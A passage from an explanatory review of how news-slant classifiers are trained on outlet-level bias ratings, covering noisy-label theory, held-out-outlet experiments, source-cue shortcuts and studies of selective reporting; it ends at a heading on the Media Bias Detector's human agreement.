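Outlet identity poses the hardest problem because every article from an outlet gets the same rating. If the text reveals the publisher, the chance that an article's label is wrong is either 0 or 1. Every neutral report from a recognisable left-rated paper is mislabelled, and collecting more of these reports will not produce a correctly labelled one. If the text does not reveal the publisher, similar reports from left, centre and right outlets mix together, and their errors may cancel. The same dataset can therefore meet Menon and colleagues' condition for a model that cannot recognise outlets but fail it for a more powerful model that can.

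Zhu and colleagues put a number on the damage. They consider the share of texts, ε, for which the noisy labels carry little or no signal about the true label, including those where the most common noisy label is wrong. In the worst case, a classifier trained only on noisy labels has an extra error of at least

ε × (K − 1) ÷ K

where K is the number of classes. With three classes and ε = 0.15, the extra error is 0.10, however large the dataset. It comes on top of the errors that even the best possible classifier makes.

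Theoretical work also shows that training on noisy labels without correction comes close to the best that any method can guarantee. This gives developers some reason to use outlet ratings as they are. Elaborate corrections will not make up for the errors in the labels unless the developer can add information, such as ratings of individual articles by people who have read them.

### Twelve outlets are a small sample

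Errors that differ from outlet to outlet may still average out over many outlets. What counts then is the number of outlets, which is usually far smaller than the number of articles. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, since neighbours resemble one another and each extra interview adds little. They measure the loss with the design effect:

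design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of articles per outlet and r is the within-outlet correlation, which measures how much more alike two articles from the same outlet are than two from different outlets. For estimating a classifier's accuracy, two articles are alike if the classifier gets both right or both wrong. Dividing the total number of articles by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent articles that would be equally informative.

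Baly and colleagues tested on 1,200 articles from 12 held-out outlets, an average of 100 per outlet. If r is 0.3, a value assumed here for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and the 1,200 articles carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. If r is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 200, still only a sixth of the number of articles.

| Outlets | Articles per outlet | Total articles | Effective sample size (r = 0.3) |
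|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 39 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 120,000 | 40 |
| 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 324 |

Collecting a hundred times as many articles from the same 12 outlets adds almost no information, but spreading the original 1,200 over 120 outlets gives eight times as much. For an observed accuracy of 0.70, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points with 1,200 independent articles and about 14 points with 39. Comparing two classifiers on the same articles is easier than these margins suggest, because both are tested on the same easy and hard outlets. Even so, a gap of two or three points on 12 outlets is weak evidence that one is better.

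The design effect strictly applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide for training. If anything, the effective sample size it gives is too large for that purpose. All 100 articles from an outlet share one label, so a developer who wants to know which features of writing go with a "left" rating has only 12 ratings to learn from.

Adding more outlets does not correct an error that all the ratings share. For example, Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings may rely on outlets' declared positions across the whole scale, because straight news counts for so little of the score.

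### What the guarantees require

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), offer a stronger promise than a correct ranking of models. Their method changes the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. If a quarter of left articles carry the label "right" and a quarter of right articles carry the label "left", the corrected penalty for an article labelled "left" is

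1.5 × (penalty if it is left) − 0.5 × (penalty if it is right)

Averaged over random label errors, the corrected penalty equals the penalty that the true label would have given. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a classifier trained with this correction approaches the best possible accuracy on true labels as the data grow, if the family of models is rich enough. On one synthetic dataset, their methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped.

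The proof needs four conditions. First, the two classes' error rates must add up to less than 1, which is probably true of outlet ratings for left against right. Second, label errors must be independent, but one mistaken outlet rating affects the labels of all that outlet's articles. Third, the chance of an error must depend only on the article's true class, but in news it also depends on the publisher and the topic. Fourth, the developer must know the error rates or find them by tuning. Tuning against a validation set with the same weak labels would favour models that recognise outlets.

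Diochnos describes another way to estimate the noise rate. If noise is random and some candidate model matches the truth exactly, the lowest disagreement with the labels among the candidates equals the noise rate. On outlet labels, a model that recognises every publisher reaches zero disagreement, so this method would estimate the noise rate as zero.

Menon and colleagues' result for uneven noise covers accuracy, and they prove that it does not extend to F-scores such as macro-F1, which is common in this field. The best classifier for accuracy calls a text "left" when the probability exceeds one half, and random errors do not change that threshold. The best F-score usually requires a different threshold. If it is 0.30 on true labels, it becomes 0.34 on noisy labels for texts with an error rate of 0.10 and 0.40 for texts with an error rate of 0.25, so no single threshold is right for both.

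Combining ratings from several organisations seems an obvious remedy, and *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) provides the theory for it. Developers write several "labelling functions" that each label some of the data imperfectly. An algorithm estimates each function's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them, weights their votes, and trains a classifier on the resulting probabilities. Ratner and colleagues prove that error can then shrink as fast with more unlabelled data as it would with more hand-labelled data. On three tasks of extracting relationships from news and scientific text, the method raised F1 by an average of 2.34 points over a baseline that took the first label available.

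The simplest version of the theory assumes that raters err independently once the true class is fixed. Suppose three raters, each right 80% of the time, all call an article left. Under that assumption, if left and right are equally likely, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that the article is left, a probability of 98%. If all three ratings reflect the same reputation, they carry no more information than one, and the probability is 80%. AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check all judge the outlet, so a neutral article from a left-leaning paper tends to get the wrong label from all three. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) reports a 2018 comparison by Holodnak and colleagues in which accuracy estimates that assumed independent labellers became less reliable as the labellers grew more dependent.

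Ratner and colleagues let developers specify which functions depend on one another, which can stop the algorithm from counting one opinion three times. Their proofs still require that, once the weak labels are known, the features of the text give no further information about the true class. Outlet ratings cannot meet this condition, because it would mean that anyone who knew an outlet's ratings could learn nothing more about an article's slant by reading it.

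Labelling functions that vary within an outlet would bring the method closer to its assumptions. One might use a newspaper's own "opinion" tag, and another might mark routine agency reports as centre. Both would separate articles that share an outlet rating, but a developer would still need some articles rated by human readers to find out how often such rules are right.

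## Classifier experiments on outlets the model has never seen

Testing a classifier on outlets left out of its training data shows how much of its score depends on recognizing the outlet. In the best-known test of this kind, accuracy fell from 80% to 37%. Later work also raised doubts about the article labels used for scoring in that study, because they appear to be mostly outlet ratings.

### High scores on familiar outlets

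In *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles*, Kulkarni, Skiena and colleagues (2018) built an early large classifier from outlet ratings. They labelled articles from 59 American outlets with each outlet's AllSides rating, then randomly sampled 120,000 articles, using 100,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The model used each article's headline, text and links. Links are informative because outlets tend to link to others on their own side.

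| Information the model used | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 34.5 |
| Links | 55.1 |
| Headline | 59.2 |
| Text | 68.9 |
| Headline and text | 69.5 |
| Headline, text and links | 79.7 |

The test articles came from the same 59 outlets as the training articles, so a model could get these scores by recognizing the outlet. The team tried to prevent this by deleting each outlet's links to itself and its standard footers, such as The Daily Beast's invitation to subscribe. But an outlet's house style and many of its linking habits remain after this cleaning, and those habits may partly explain why links added ten points.

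Some of the model's mistakes reflect problems with the labels more than with the model. It classed "Tourist dies hiking in Australia Outback heat" as left, which counted as an error because a right-rated outlet had published the story. Few readers would put the story on either side. The team had kept non-political articles because it thought even sport and health coverage can reflect ideology.

Kulkarni and colleagues also ranked outlets by the average probability that the model gave to each side. CNN was the most left-aligned, ahead of the openly progressive Mother Jones and ThinkProgress. That is an odd result for a measure of slant, but less odd if the probabilities reflected how confidently the model could match an article to a left-rated outlet.

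### A competition with two answer keys

SemEval is a recurring competition in which research teams build systems for the same language-processing task. In *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) asked teams to detect hyperpartisan articles, meaning articles so one-sided that they ignore opposing views or attack them fiercely. The task did not distinguish left from right.

The organisers supplied two collections. The larger held 754,000 articles, each labelled according to its publisher's rating in lists by BuzzFeed News and Media Bias/Fact Check. The smaller held 1,273 articles, each rated by three people on a five-point scale. The organisers dropped articles on which the raters disagreed strongly or were unsure, and the remaining labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.5. Within each collection, no publisher appeared in both the training and the test articles.

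Forty-two teams submitted working systems. Both test sets were half hyperpartisan, so guessing would score 50%.

| System | Main training labels | Accuracy on article labels | Accuracy on publisher labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner on article labels | 645 article labels | 82.2% | 64.3% |
| Saleh and colleagues | 600,000 publisher labels | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| Winner on publisher labels | Tuned for publisher labels | 65.6% | 70.6% |

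The winning team on article labels tried to use the publisher-labelled articles too, but found no way to benefit from them. The teams in second and third place also trained only on article labels, although the third used the larger publisher-labelled collection to pick out telling phrases. The five teams that the organisers list as training only on publisher labels scored between 57.8% and 72.9% on article labels. The system that came first on publisher labels came 27th on article labels.

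*Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Saleh, Baly and colleagues, 2019) describes the best of those five systems. It learned from publisher labels but agreed better with the human raters than with the publisher labels in the test, partly because the article test contained only fairly clear cases and partly because publisher labels are often wrong about individual articles. If those errors were random and the two test sets equally hard, the noise formula would give an error rate of about 26% for the publisher labels.

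The team's later experiments show how publisher labels can mislead a developer choosing between versions of a system. As the team added features such as readability and richness of vocabulary, accuracy on 645 article labels rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, while accuracy on publisher labels fell from 56.7% to 51.6%. Some of the rise was to be expected, because the team had tuned the system on those 645 articles. Still, a developer with only publisher labels would have kept the simplest version.

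Kiesel and colleagues had expected the size of the larger collection to outweigh its errors. It did not, and they suggest the reason is that the errors fall on the most informative articles. These are the neutral articles from partisan publishers and the partisan articles from neutral ones, which a classifier needs to separate partisanship from house style.

### The same test articles, familiar and unfamiliar

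Baly and three colleagues, who had all worked on Saleh's system, tried a year later in *We Can Detect Your Bias* to keep a classifier from relying on an article's publisher. They downloaded a corpus from AllSides that covers 73 outlets and 109 topics. The most frequent topics had articles from the left, centre and right, so that a model could not simply associate a topic such as immigration with one side. They also deleted the names of authors and outlets from the text.

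The held-out-outlet version of each classifier was trained on 22,969 articles from 46 outlets and tuned on articles from 15 others. The random-split version was trained on 26,828 articles from all 73 outlets. The training sets were similar in size, and both versions were tested on the same 1,200 articles.

The team compared two kinds of neural network. An LSTM processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. BERT, a larger model from Google, has already learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words.

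| Classifier | Test outlets in training data? | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest class | – | 41.7% | 19.6 |
| LSTM | Yes | 66.2% | 65.5 |
| LSTM | No | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| BERT | Yes | 79.8% | 80.2 |
| BERT | No | 36.8% | 35.5 |

On unfamiliar outlets, BERT was less accurate than a program that always gives the same answer. Its macro-F1 was higher, so it had learned something, but not much. A test on 12 outlets has a wide margin of error, but a 43-point drop is too large to be explained by the choice of outlets.

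In a separate experiment, the team trained BERT to name the outlet that had published an article. It chose correctly among 73 outlets 80.1% of the time, compared with 10.2% for always naming the most common outlet. Removing names had clearly not removed the outlet's identity. BERT also beat the LSTM by much more on outlets seen in training than on unseen ones. Baly and colleagues cite a 2019 study of propaganda detection in which more powerful models likewise lost more accuracy on sources they had not seen.

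The mistakes also fit this explanation. The paper reports the average distance between the model's answer and the label, counting 1 for a neighbouring class and 2 for confusing left with right. Subtracting the error rate from that average gives the share of articles placed on the opposite side. On familiar outlets, BERT misclassified about 20% of articles and placed about 13% of all articles on the opposite side. A model judging content should miss by one class more often than by two, but one that mistakes one outlet for another can miss by either.

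### Hiding the outlet from the model

Baly and colleagues tried two remedies. Adversarial training, which they adapted from work on image recognition, adds a second task. An encoder turns each article into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. One classifier uses the vector to predict left, centre or right, and another uses it to predict the outlet. Training reduces

total loss = (sum of slant losses) − λ × (sum of outlet losses)

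Each sum runs over all training articles. Training lowers the outlet classifier's loss as usual, but the minus sign reverses the corrections that the classifier passes back to the encoder. Training therefore changes the encoder's vectors to make clues to the outlet less useful, while still adjusting them to help the slant classifier. The weight λ controls the strength of the reversed corrections. The team tried values from 0 to 1 and got the best results with 0.7.

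There is a cost to this. If the outlet nearly determines the label, hiding the outlet also hides much of what predicts the label.

The other remedy, triplet loss, trains the encoder on groups of three articles about the same topic before it learns to classify. The first article is the anchor, *a*. The positive example, *p*, has the same label as the anchor but comes from a different outlet. The negative example, *n*, has a different label but comes from the same outlet. The loss is

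loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two articles' vectors and ε is a margin. Suppose the anchor is 5 units from the positive example and 2 from the negative one, and the margin is 1. The loss is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, so the encoder moves the vectors. If the distances later become 2 and 4, the sum is −1, the loss is 0 and no further change is necessary. Articles with the same label end up close together even when they come from different outlets.

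However, every triplet needs two articles from the same outlet with different labels, so at least one label must differ from the outlet's own rating. Only 1,080 articles in the corpus have such a label. The team used 35,017 triplets, so each of these articles must have appeared in at least 32 triplets on average. What the encoder learned therefore depends heavily on why those few articles have unusual labels.

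The team also tried the opposite approach, giving the model information about the outlet. For each outlet, they collected the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 Twitter followers, turned them into vectors, and averaged these into one vector that they attached to all of the outlet's articles. The table shows the results for unseen outlets, with BERT as the model in every setup that processed the article.

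| Information and method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Placed on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, no remedy | 36.8% | 35.5 | 27% |
| Article, adversarial training | 46.2% | 43.9 | 5% |
| Article, triplet loss | 51.4% | 48.3 | 2% |
| Followers only | 62.7% | 60.3 | 5% |
| Followers and article, no remedy | 63.1% | 60.4 | 3% |
| Followers and article, triplet loss | 72.0% | 64.3 | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the reported averages and is approximate. At least one related figure in the paper must be wrong. The reported average distance is 0.32 for a model that combined triplet loss with the outlet's Wikipedia page, but half of that model's answers were wrong and each wrong answer counts for at least 1, which would make the average at least 0.5.

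Both remedies helped and nearly eliminated confusion between left and right. But the best model using only the article was just ten points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The team trained each model once, so the five-point gap between the two remedies is too small to show which is better.

A classifier given only the profiles of an outlet's followers beat every model that used only the text of the articles. It had to give all of an outlet's articles the same answer, so it was predicting an outlet rating. Its success is unsurprising, since measures of an outlet's audience agree fairly well with AllSides' ratings. Adding the text with triplet loss brought another nine points, so the text carried useful information, but that information could be about the kind of outlet rather than the slant of the particular article.

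### Whether the corpus has article labels

Baly and colleagues present their labels as judgements of individual articles. But *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) says that each article's label in the same corpus is the rating of the outlet that published it.

AllSides' own pages support Chun and colleagues. AllSides says that it assigns its ratings to "each media outlet or writer", and the methods it describes include none for rating single articles. AllSides' *How Did We Get That Bias Rating?* explains that some ratings are preliminary because the company often finds interesting articles from sources it knows little about. AllSides also reports that a third of the articles it publishes each day come from each side, but it counts each article by its source's rating.

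The company's article pages work in the same way. For example, AllSides' *Disregarding Trump criticism, Fox host refers to 'AI' instead of 'super intelligence'* (2026) links to a Washington Post report about a television presenter's choice of words. The page files the report under "From the Left" and shows the newspaper's Lean Left rating. A separate link, "Check for Bias", leads to a tool for checking the article itself. AllSides also lists reports on the same dispute from Newsweek, with its Center rating, and the Washington Examiner, with its Lean Right rating.

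These pages are more recent than the corpus, so AllSides may have labelled articles differently in 2020. If the labels are inherited, the 3.11% that differ from the outlet's rating may come from separate ratings within an outlet. AllSides rates some opinion pages and individual columnists separately, so a newspaper's opinion column could have a different label from its news reports without anyone judging the column itself. If this accounts for most of the 1,080 exceptions, the triplets may have partly taught the encoder to tell opinion writing from news.

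AllSides' editors choose the articles by hand to show how different sides cover a story. They may well pick articles typical of an outlet's side, in which case the labels would fit these articles better than they would fit a random sample of the outlet's work, though nobody has measured how much better.

A lookup table of outlet ratings would match about 97% of the labels without using the text. BERT's 79.8% on familiar outlets is therefore weak evidence that it can detect slant. The low scores on unseen outlets are also ambiguous, because a correct judgement counts as a mistake when the outlet's rating doesn't fit the article. If such mismatches were as common here as in Solaiman's sample, a classifier that judged every article correctly would match only about half of the labels from left- and right-rated outlets.

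### One sentence can change the answer

Chun and colleagues trained a model to name the publisher of articles in Baly's corpus, then picked out the sentences that influenced it most. Some were leftovers from web pages, such as "You can unsubscribe at any time" in Politico articles. Others reflected the outlet's style. Fox News articles often contained double dashes, and The New York Times and The Washington Times used "Mr." more than other outlets did. A developer can delete subscription notices, but it is hard to remove every trace of house style.

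Next, they trained six common types of model to predict slant. The models reached 78% to 87% accuracy on a random split, with the same outlets in the training and test data. The team then froze each model and trained only a new final layer to name the publisher. The models had never been trained on that task, but the new layer named the right outlet from their vectors 54% to 78% of the time. RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, was best at both tasks.

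To test whether the models relied on this information, Chun and colleagues put a typical sentence from one outlet at the start of an article from an outlet on a different political side. The most effective sentences changed BERT's answer in 62% of cases and RoBERTa's in 57%. These averages leave out at least half of the sentences the team tried, so they measure how vulnerable the models are rather than how often a stray sentence would change an ordinary result.

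Adversarial training made models less sensitive to typical sentences from most left- and right-rated outlets, but the most effective phrases from The Hill or USA Today still changed about 90% of answers. Chun and colleagues designed a model that selects the sentences that help to predict slant but not the publisher, then classifies the article from those alone. Inserted sentences changed this model's answer in at most 18% of cases, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 68%, and to 63% in a version with an extra safeguard.

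The paper acknowledges that its method may also discard real signs of slant. An outlet's preferred terms for abortion or immigration help identify the outlet, but they can also be framing bias. Because the labels are outlet ratings, the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the model's lost ability was recognising outlets and how much was judging slant.

### How much article labels help

Tests on articles that people have rated individually give a clearer comparison. Martindale (2020), in *Detecting Bias in News Article Content with Machine Learning*, labeled about 20,000 articles with their outlets' ratings and trained classifiers on them. The test set was 1,600 articles with individual scores from the Media Bias Chart, presumably the one by Ad Fontes Media. Martindale also trained classifiers on article scores from that set.

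| Task | Trained on outlet labels | Trained on article labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable or unreliable | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| Biased or unbiased | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| Left, centre or right | 53.5% | 64.4% |

Article labels were better for all three tasks, and the gap was widest for the direction of bias. Outlet recognition may explain part of that gap, because Martindale doesn't say whether the classifiers trained on article labels were tested on outlets that were also in their training data. The choice of rating organisation made little difference. For the biased-or-unbiased task, labels from AllSides gave 67.5% accuracy and labels from Media Bias Monitor, the audience-based measure, gave 68.8%.

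The model's agreement with the labels varied much more between outlets, from 5% to 97% when Martindale tested it on outlets it had not seen. Agreement of 5% on a yes-or-no question means the model almost always contradicts the label, so Martindale reversed the labels of outlets with less than 25% agreement. After that, accuracy on the individually scored articles rose from 67.5% to 69.9%.

Yeh (2019), in *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, ran a similar comparison on the English SemEval articles and the Dutch collection that Yeh had helped to build. The table shows F1 scores for the partisan class from one type of classifier, which uses words and short word sequences, on progressively stricter tests.

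| Test | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher labels, familiar outlets | 90.6 | 87.0 |
| Publisher labels, unseen outlets | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Article labels | 59.8 | 48.7 |
| Article labels, always answering "partisan" | 53.9 | 41.6 |

A score near 90 fell to within about seven points of the score of a program that labels everything partisan. Yeh points out that Kulkarni and colleagues probably reported scores that were too high because they tested on a random split. The Dutch test used the same 11 newspapers as the training data, so its low score probably comes from the poor match between publisher labels and readers' judgements.

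Training on article labels raised the best F1 from 62.8 to 72.6 in English and from 48.8 to 59.0 in Dutch. It used about 390 English articles and 460 Dutch ones, compared with 300,000 and 100,000 articles with publisher labels. Yeh does not report separating outlets between training and test data when training on article labels, so some of the gain may come from recognizing outlets. SemEval's winner is stronger evidence because it was trained on 645 article labels and tested only on new publishers.

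In Yeh's English experiments, classifiers trained on 5,000 publisher-labeled articles did about as well as those trained on 300,000, so more labels did not close the gap. Removing the words that best identified publishers raised one English score from 59.8 to 63.4 but lowered the corresponding Dutch score by a point.

One practical advantage of weak labels was that the classifiers missed few partisan articles. One English classifier found 96% of them, although 57% of the articles it flagged were not partisan. An editor could use such a tool to choose which articles to check by hand, but it would be a bad way to label articles for readers.

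### Using weak labels before article labels

Developers can also use the large collection for preliminary training and article labels for the final training. Drissi, Sandoval and colleagues (2019), in *Harvey Mudd College at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, worried that publisher labels would teach their model to judge the source, so they discarded those labels. They trained BERT to fill in missing words in the 600,000 articles before training it on 516 hand-labelled ones. The preliminary training raised accuracy from 76.7% to 79.8% when the model processed 100 word pieces of each article and from 75.9% to 82.9% with 250, but lowered it from 79.1% to 75.2% with 500. The validation set held only 129 articles, so these differences amount to four to nine articles.

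BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), published by Timo Spinde and colleagues in 2021, is a collection of 3,700 news sentences that trained experts labelled for biased wording. The team trained a BERT-based model first on a larger set with weak labels derived from outlets, and then on the experts' labels. The weak labels improved the result, and the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.804 against the experts' judgements.

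This is compatible with the SemEval results. In BABE, the model trained on the experts' labels last, so they could correct errors from the first stage, and the test used expert labels too. The model also had to recognise biased wording rather than decide which side it favoured. BABE used single sentences, which give a model less opportunity to identify the publisher than whole articles do.

### Where the method stands now

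Pre-trained language models have weakened the case for copying outlet ratings. They already represent much of the linguistic information a classifier needs, so classifiers built on them can learn from far fewer labelled articles. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (Mohan, 2025) set aside SemEval's publisher labels as too noisy and used only the 645 hand-labelled articles. A classifier built on vectors from Llama 4 Scout, a large language model from Meta, reached 92.6% accuracy. An LSTM that processes text in both directions, an older type of network, reached 83.7%.

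The 92.6% is not directly comparable with the 82.2% that won the competition. Mohan divided the 645 articles into ten parts and tested on each in turn, but did not say whether articles from the same publisher stayed in the same part. Always answering "not hyperpartisan" would score 63% on that set, compared with 50% on the competition's test. The articles had also been public for years, so the language model may have been trained on some of them. Still, a few hundred article labels and a modern language model look like a better starting point than hundreds of thousands of publisher labels.

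Outlet ratings are still common in training data, and any errors in the labels of Baly's corpus also affect the scores of language models that researchers now test on it.

Article labels do not solve the problem of omission. Drissi and colleagues cut the text into blocks of four word pieces (whole words or parts of words) and shuffled the blocks. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%, so it got nearly all of its accuracy from short phrases, which cannot show which facts a reporter left out.

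## Content analysis of selective reporting and omission

An outlet can favour one side by choosing which true stories to run, even if none of its articles is slanted. A rating of the whole outlet can reflect that choice, but it may then be wrong about every article labelled with it.

### A slanted outlet with neutral articles

Suppose that ten newsworthy events happen in a month. Five damage party X, which is on the right, and five damage party Y, which is on the left. Three outlets cover them, always in neutral words:

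| Outlet | Events damaging X that it reports | Events damaging Y that it reports | Outlet rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Left |
| B | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Right |
| C | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Centre |

Readers would rate each of outlet A's six articles neutral, so the average rating would be neutral too. You can see the slant only by comparing A's coverage with the full list of events, because A reported all the bad news about X but only a fifth of the bad news about Y.

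Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the 12 articles from A and B, using the outlets' ratings as labels. All 12 labels are wrong. Of the six articles about events that damaged X, five carry the label "left", so the classifier learns to label bad news about X "left". When the developer runs it on outlet C, it labels five of C's neutral reports "left" and the other five "right".

This error is hard to catch. The classifier would label five of A's six articles "left", so a check of outlet averages would rate A correctly. Testing on held-out outlets might not expose the error either, because other left-leaning outlets will probably favour the same stories. Balancing topics across left, centre and right, as Baly and colleagues did, does not fully solve the problem, because two outlets can both cover immigration but choose different events, such as a wrongful deportation and a crime by a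 migrant.

Software that selects news can create the same slant. If a news assistant picked A's six events and summarised each one faithfully, comparing each summary with its source would not reveal the slant.

If X's politicians had been involved in five damaging events that month and Y's in only one, the same six articles would be complete coverage. To measure selection bias, a researcher therefore needs a record of events that does not come from the outlets under study.

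### Political scandals

Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals*, compiled a list of American financial scandals between 1997 and 2007 from the websites and reports of the FBI and the Justice Department rather than newspapers. They found 32 scandals that met their criteria, 13 involving Democrats and 19 involving Republicans. For about 200 newspapers, they counted the articles that contained the politician's name and a word such as "indict" or "scandal". They divided this count by the newspaper's total output, which they estimated from the number of articles containing the word "and". They measured each newspaper's partisanship by its election endorsements, adjusted for which candidates were incumbents or had held high office.

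Puglisi and Snyder found that newspapers that tended to endorse Democrats gave relatively more coverage to Republican scandals, and newspapers that tended to endorse Republicans did the opposite. A newspaper one standard deviation more Democratic than average gave 26% more coverage to Republican scandals than to Democratic ones. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between The Denver Post and The New York Times. The pattern also appeared in the news pages, and it persisted after adjusting for how each newspaper's readers voted. The effect is small in absolute terms, since only about 2.5 in 10,000 stories concerned these scandals.

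Readers have little chance of noticing such omissions because, as Puglisi and Snyder point out, someone who sees no news on a subject cannot easily tell whether nothing happened or the newspaper decided not to report it.

Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, looked for selection across all political topics. They started with 803,146 articles that 15 American outlets published in 2013, and used classifiers to find the 14% that concerned politics. Online workers then judged 10,502 of these, a sample weighted towards the most-read articles. The workers chose each article's topic from a list and rated how positive or negative it was towards each party. The main results on slant use only ratings from workers who did not see the outlet's name.

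Outlets covered most topics in similar proportions whatever their politics. Between Fox News and The New York Times, the correlation in topic coverage was 0.83. Scandals were the only topics whose share of coverage varied significantly with an outlet's slant:

| Share of political articles | The New York Times | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic scandals | 4% | Almost 10% |
| Republican scandals | 4% | 1.5% |

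In a training set with equal numbers of political articles from these two outlets, about 71% of the articles on Democratic scandals would carry Fox's "right" label, and about 73% of those on Republican scandals would carry the Times's "left" label. A classifier could learn to associate the party involved in a scandal with a label even if both outlets worded their articles the same way.

The finding that other topics showed little selection is weaker than it looks because the topics are broad. Two outlets could each devote a tenth of their political coverage to the economy while one reported rising wages and the other rising prices. Puglisi and Snyder examine single events, but only scandals. The finding also comes from 2013, which had no presidential or midterm election, and Budak and colleagues note that other periods may be more partisan.

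Their ratings also raise a problem with how slant is defined. In both The New York Times and Fox News, stories about Republican scandals scored furthest left and stories about Democratic scandals furthest right. Budak and colleagues remark that the Times would struggle to write a net-left article about a Democratic scandal. A worker who honestly rates an article as negative towards Democrats may be describing the event more than the reporting. Workers using this scale would probably rate most of outlet A's articles as left-leaning, and their average would correctly place A on the left. But they would also rate half of outlet C's balanced coverage as left and half as right. Such scores are useful for summarizing an outlet's coverage, but using them to label single articles would mislabel accurate reports of bad news as biased.

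### Variation within an outlet

On Budak and colleagues' scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), The New York Times averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. This gap of 0.16 was the widest between any two mainstream outlets in the study, but a single step in a worker's rating of a party counts for 0.5. The workers rated about 70% of the news reports in the Times as neutral, 20% as net-left and 10% as net-right. If a developer labelled all of these reports "left", about one label in five would match the workers' ratings.

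Opinion pieces fit their outlets' reputations much better than news reports did. At Fox News, opinion pieces averaged 0.28 and news reports 0.03, and 63% of the opinion pieces were net-right. If news and opinion share one outlet label, the label therefore fits most of the opinion pieces but not most of the news reports, which are the larger group.

The study may make outlets look more neutral than they are, for two reasons. The workers rated how articles treated the parties, so an article could argue for a liberal policy and still count as neutral. Most outlets were also critical of both parties. Conservative outlets treated Republicans much as centrist outlets did but were harsher on Democrats, and liberal outlets did the reverse. Because outlets criticised their opponents but gave their allies little praise, the gap between outlets was narrower.

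In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) used audience data to study how stories from the same outlet differ. They matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored political stories shared in 2017 and 2018 from −1 to +1 by the likely party of the people who shared them, with Democrats at the negative end. They compared each story's score with its outlet's average.

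To check that the story scores reflected content, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers judged whether 1,000 stories would appeal more to Democrats or to Republicans. Their judgements correlated at 0.75 with the story scores and 0.55 with the outlet scores. The team had oversampled stories whose audience was unusual for their outlet, so the outlet scores would probably match the judgements more closely on ordinary stories.

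An outlet's average score can hide differences between its stories. The Wall Street Journal scored −0.34, close to the average of −0.39 for all political sharing in the sample. But its ten stories with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were news reports that were good for Democrats and bad for Republicans. Twitter users did the selecting here, by sharing whichever reports suited their side.

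An outlet gets an extreme score only if nearly all its stories attract one side, but it can get a moderate score either from stories that both sides share or from a mix of stories shared mainly by one side or the other. Green and colleagues found that outlets with moderate scores most often had stories whose audiences differed from the outlet's average. At The New York Times, which scored −0.59, only 5% of stories did. If content varies in the same way, "centre" will often be the least informative outlet label.

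A story's audience is an imperfect guide to its content, however. Nearly all Times stories had an audience typical of the paper, although the workers in Budak and colleagues' study rated most of its news reports neutral. This is probably because Democrats share neutral reports from a newspaper they already read.

### How the Media Bias Detector works

*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi et al., 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to measure selection and framing together from the text of articles. The system labels each article separately, and users can combine the labels by topic, event or publisher. The published dataset covers more than 140,000 articles from 2024 by ten publishers, including HuffPost and The Guardian on the left and Fox News and Breitbart on the right. The team added 11 more publishers in May 2025.

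The system captures each publisher's home page five times a day, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Eastern Time. It ranks the articles by their distance from the top of the page and the size of their headlines and any images, and labels the 20 most prominent.

The team uses GPT-4o for most of the labelling and does not give it the publisher's name. The model first writes an analysis of the article's political lean, meaning how far it aligns, openly or implicitly, with the viewpoints, policies or concerns of one party. It then scores the lean from −5 (pro-Democratic) to +5 (pro-Republican). GPT-4o also scores the article's tone from −5 to +5, classifies it as a report, an analysis or an opinion piece, and assigns it one of 33 topics. It labels each sentence by type (such as fact, opinion or quotation), tone and any party mentioned.

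An article's topic can affect its lean score even if the reporting is neutral. GPT-4o tends to score articles that support social justice movements as Democratic-leaning, even when they neither endorse nor criticise a party. Its scores are therefore ambiguous in the same way as Budak and colleagues' ratings.

To compare publishers on the same event, the system works in three steps:

1. It turns each of the day's articles into a vector and links any two whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is at least 0.85. A linked group of three or more articles becomes an event.
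2. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, gives the event a title. GPT-4o then adds related articles that the first step missed and flags unrelated ones for removal.
3. Within each event, the system takes the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as facts and groups similar ones, this time with a threshold of 0.8. GPT-4o-mini summarises each group in one statement.

If most publishers have a sentence in a group and one does not, that publisher may have left out a fact that its competitors reported.

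### How well its labels match human judgement

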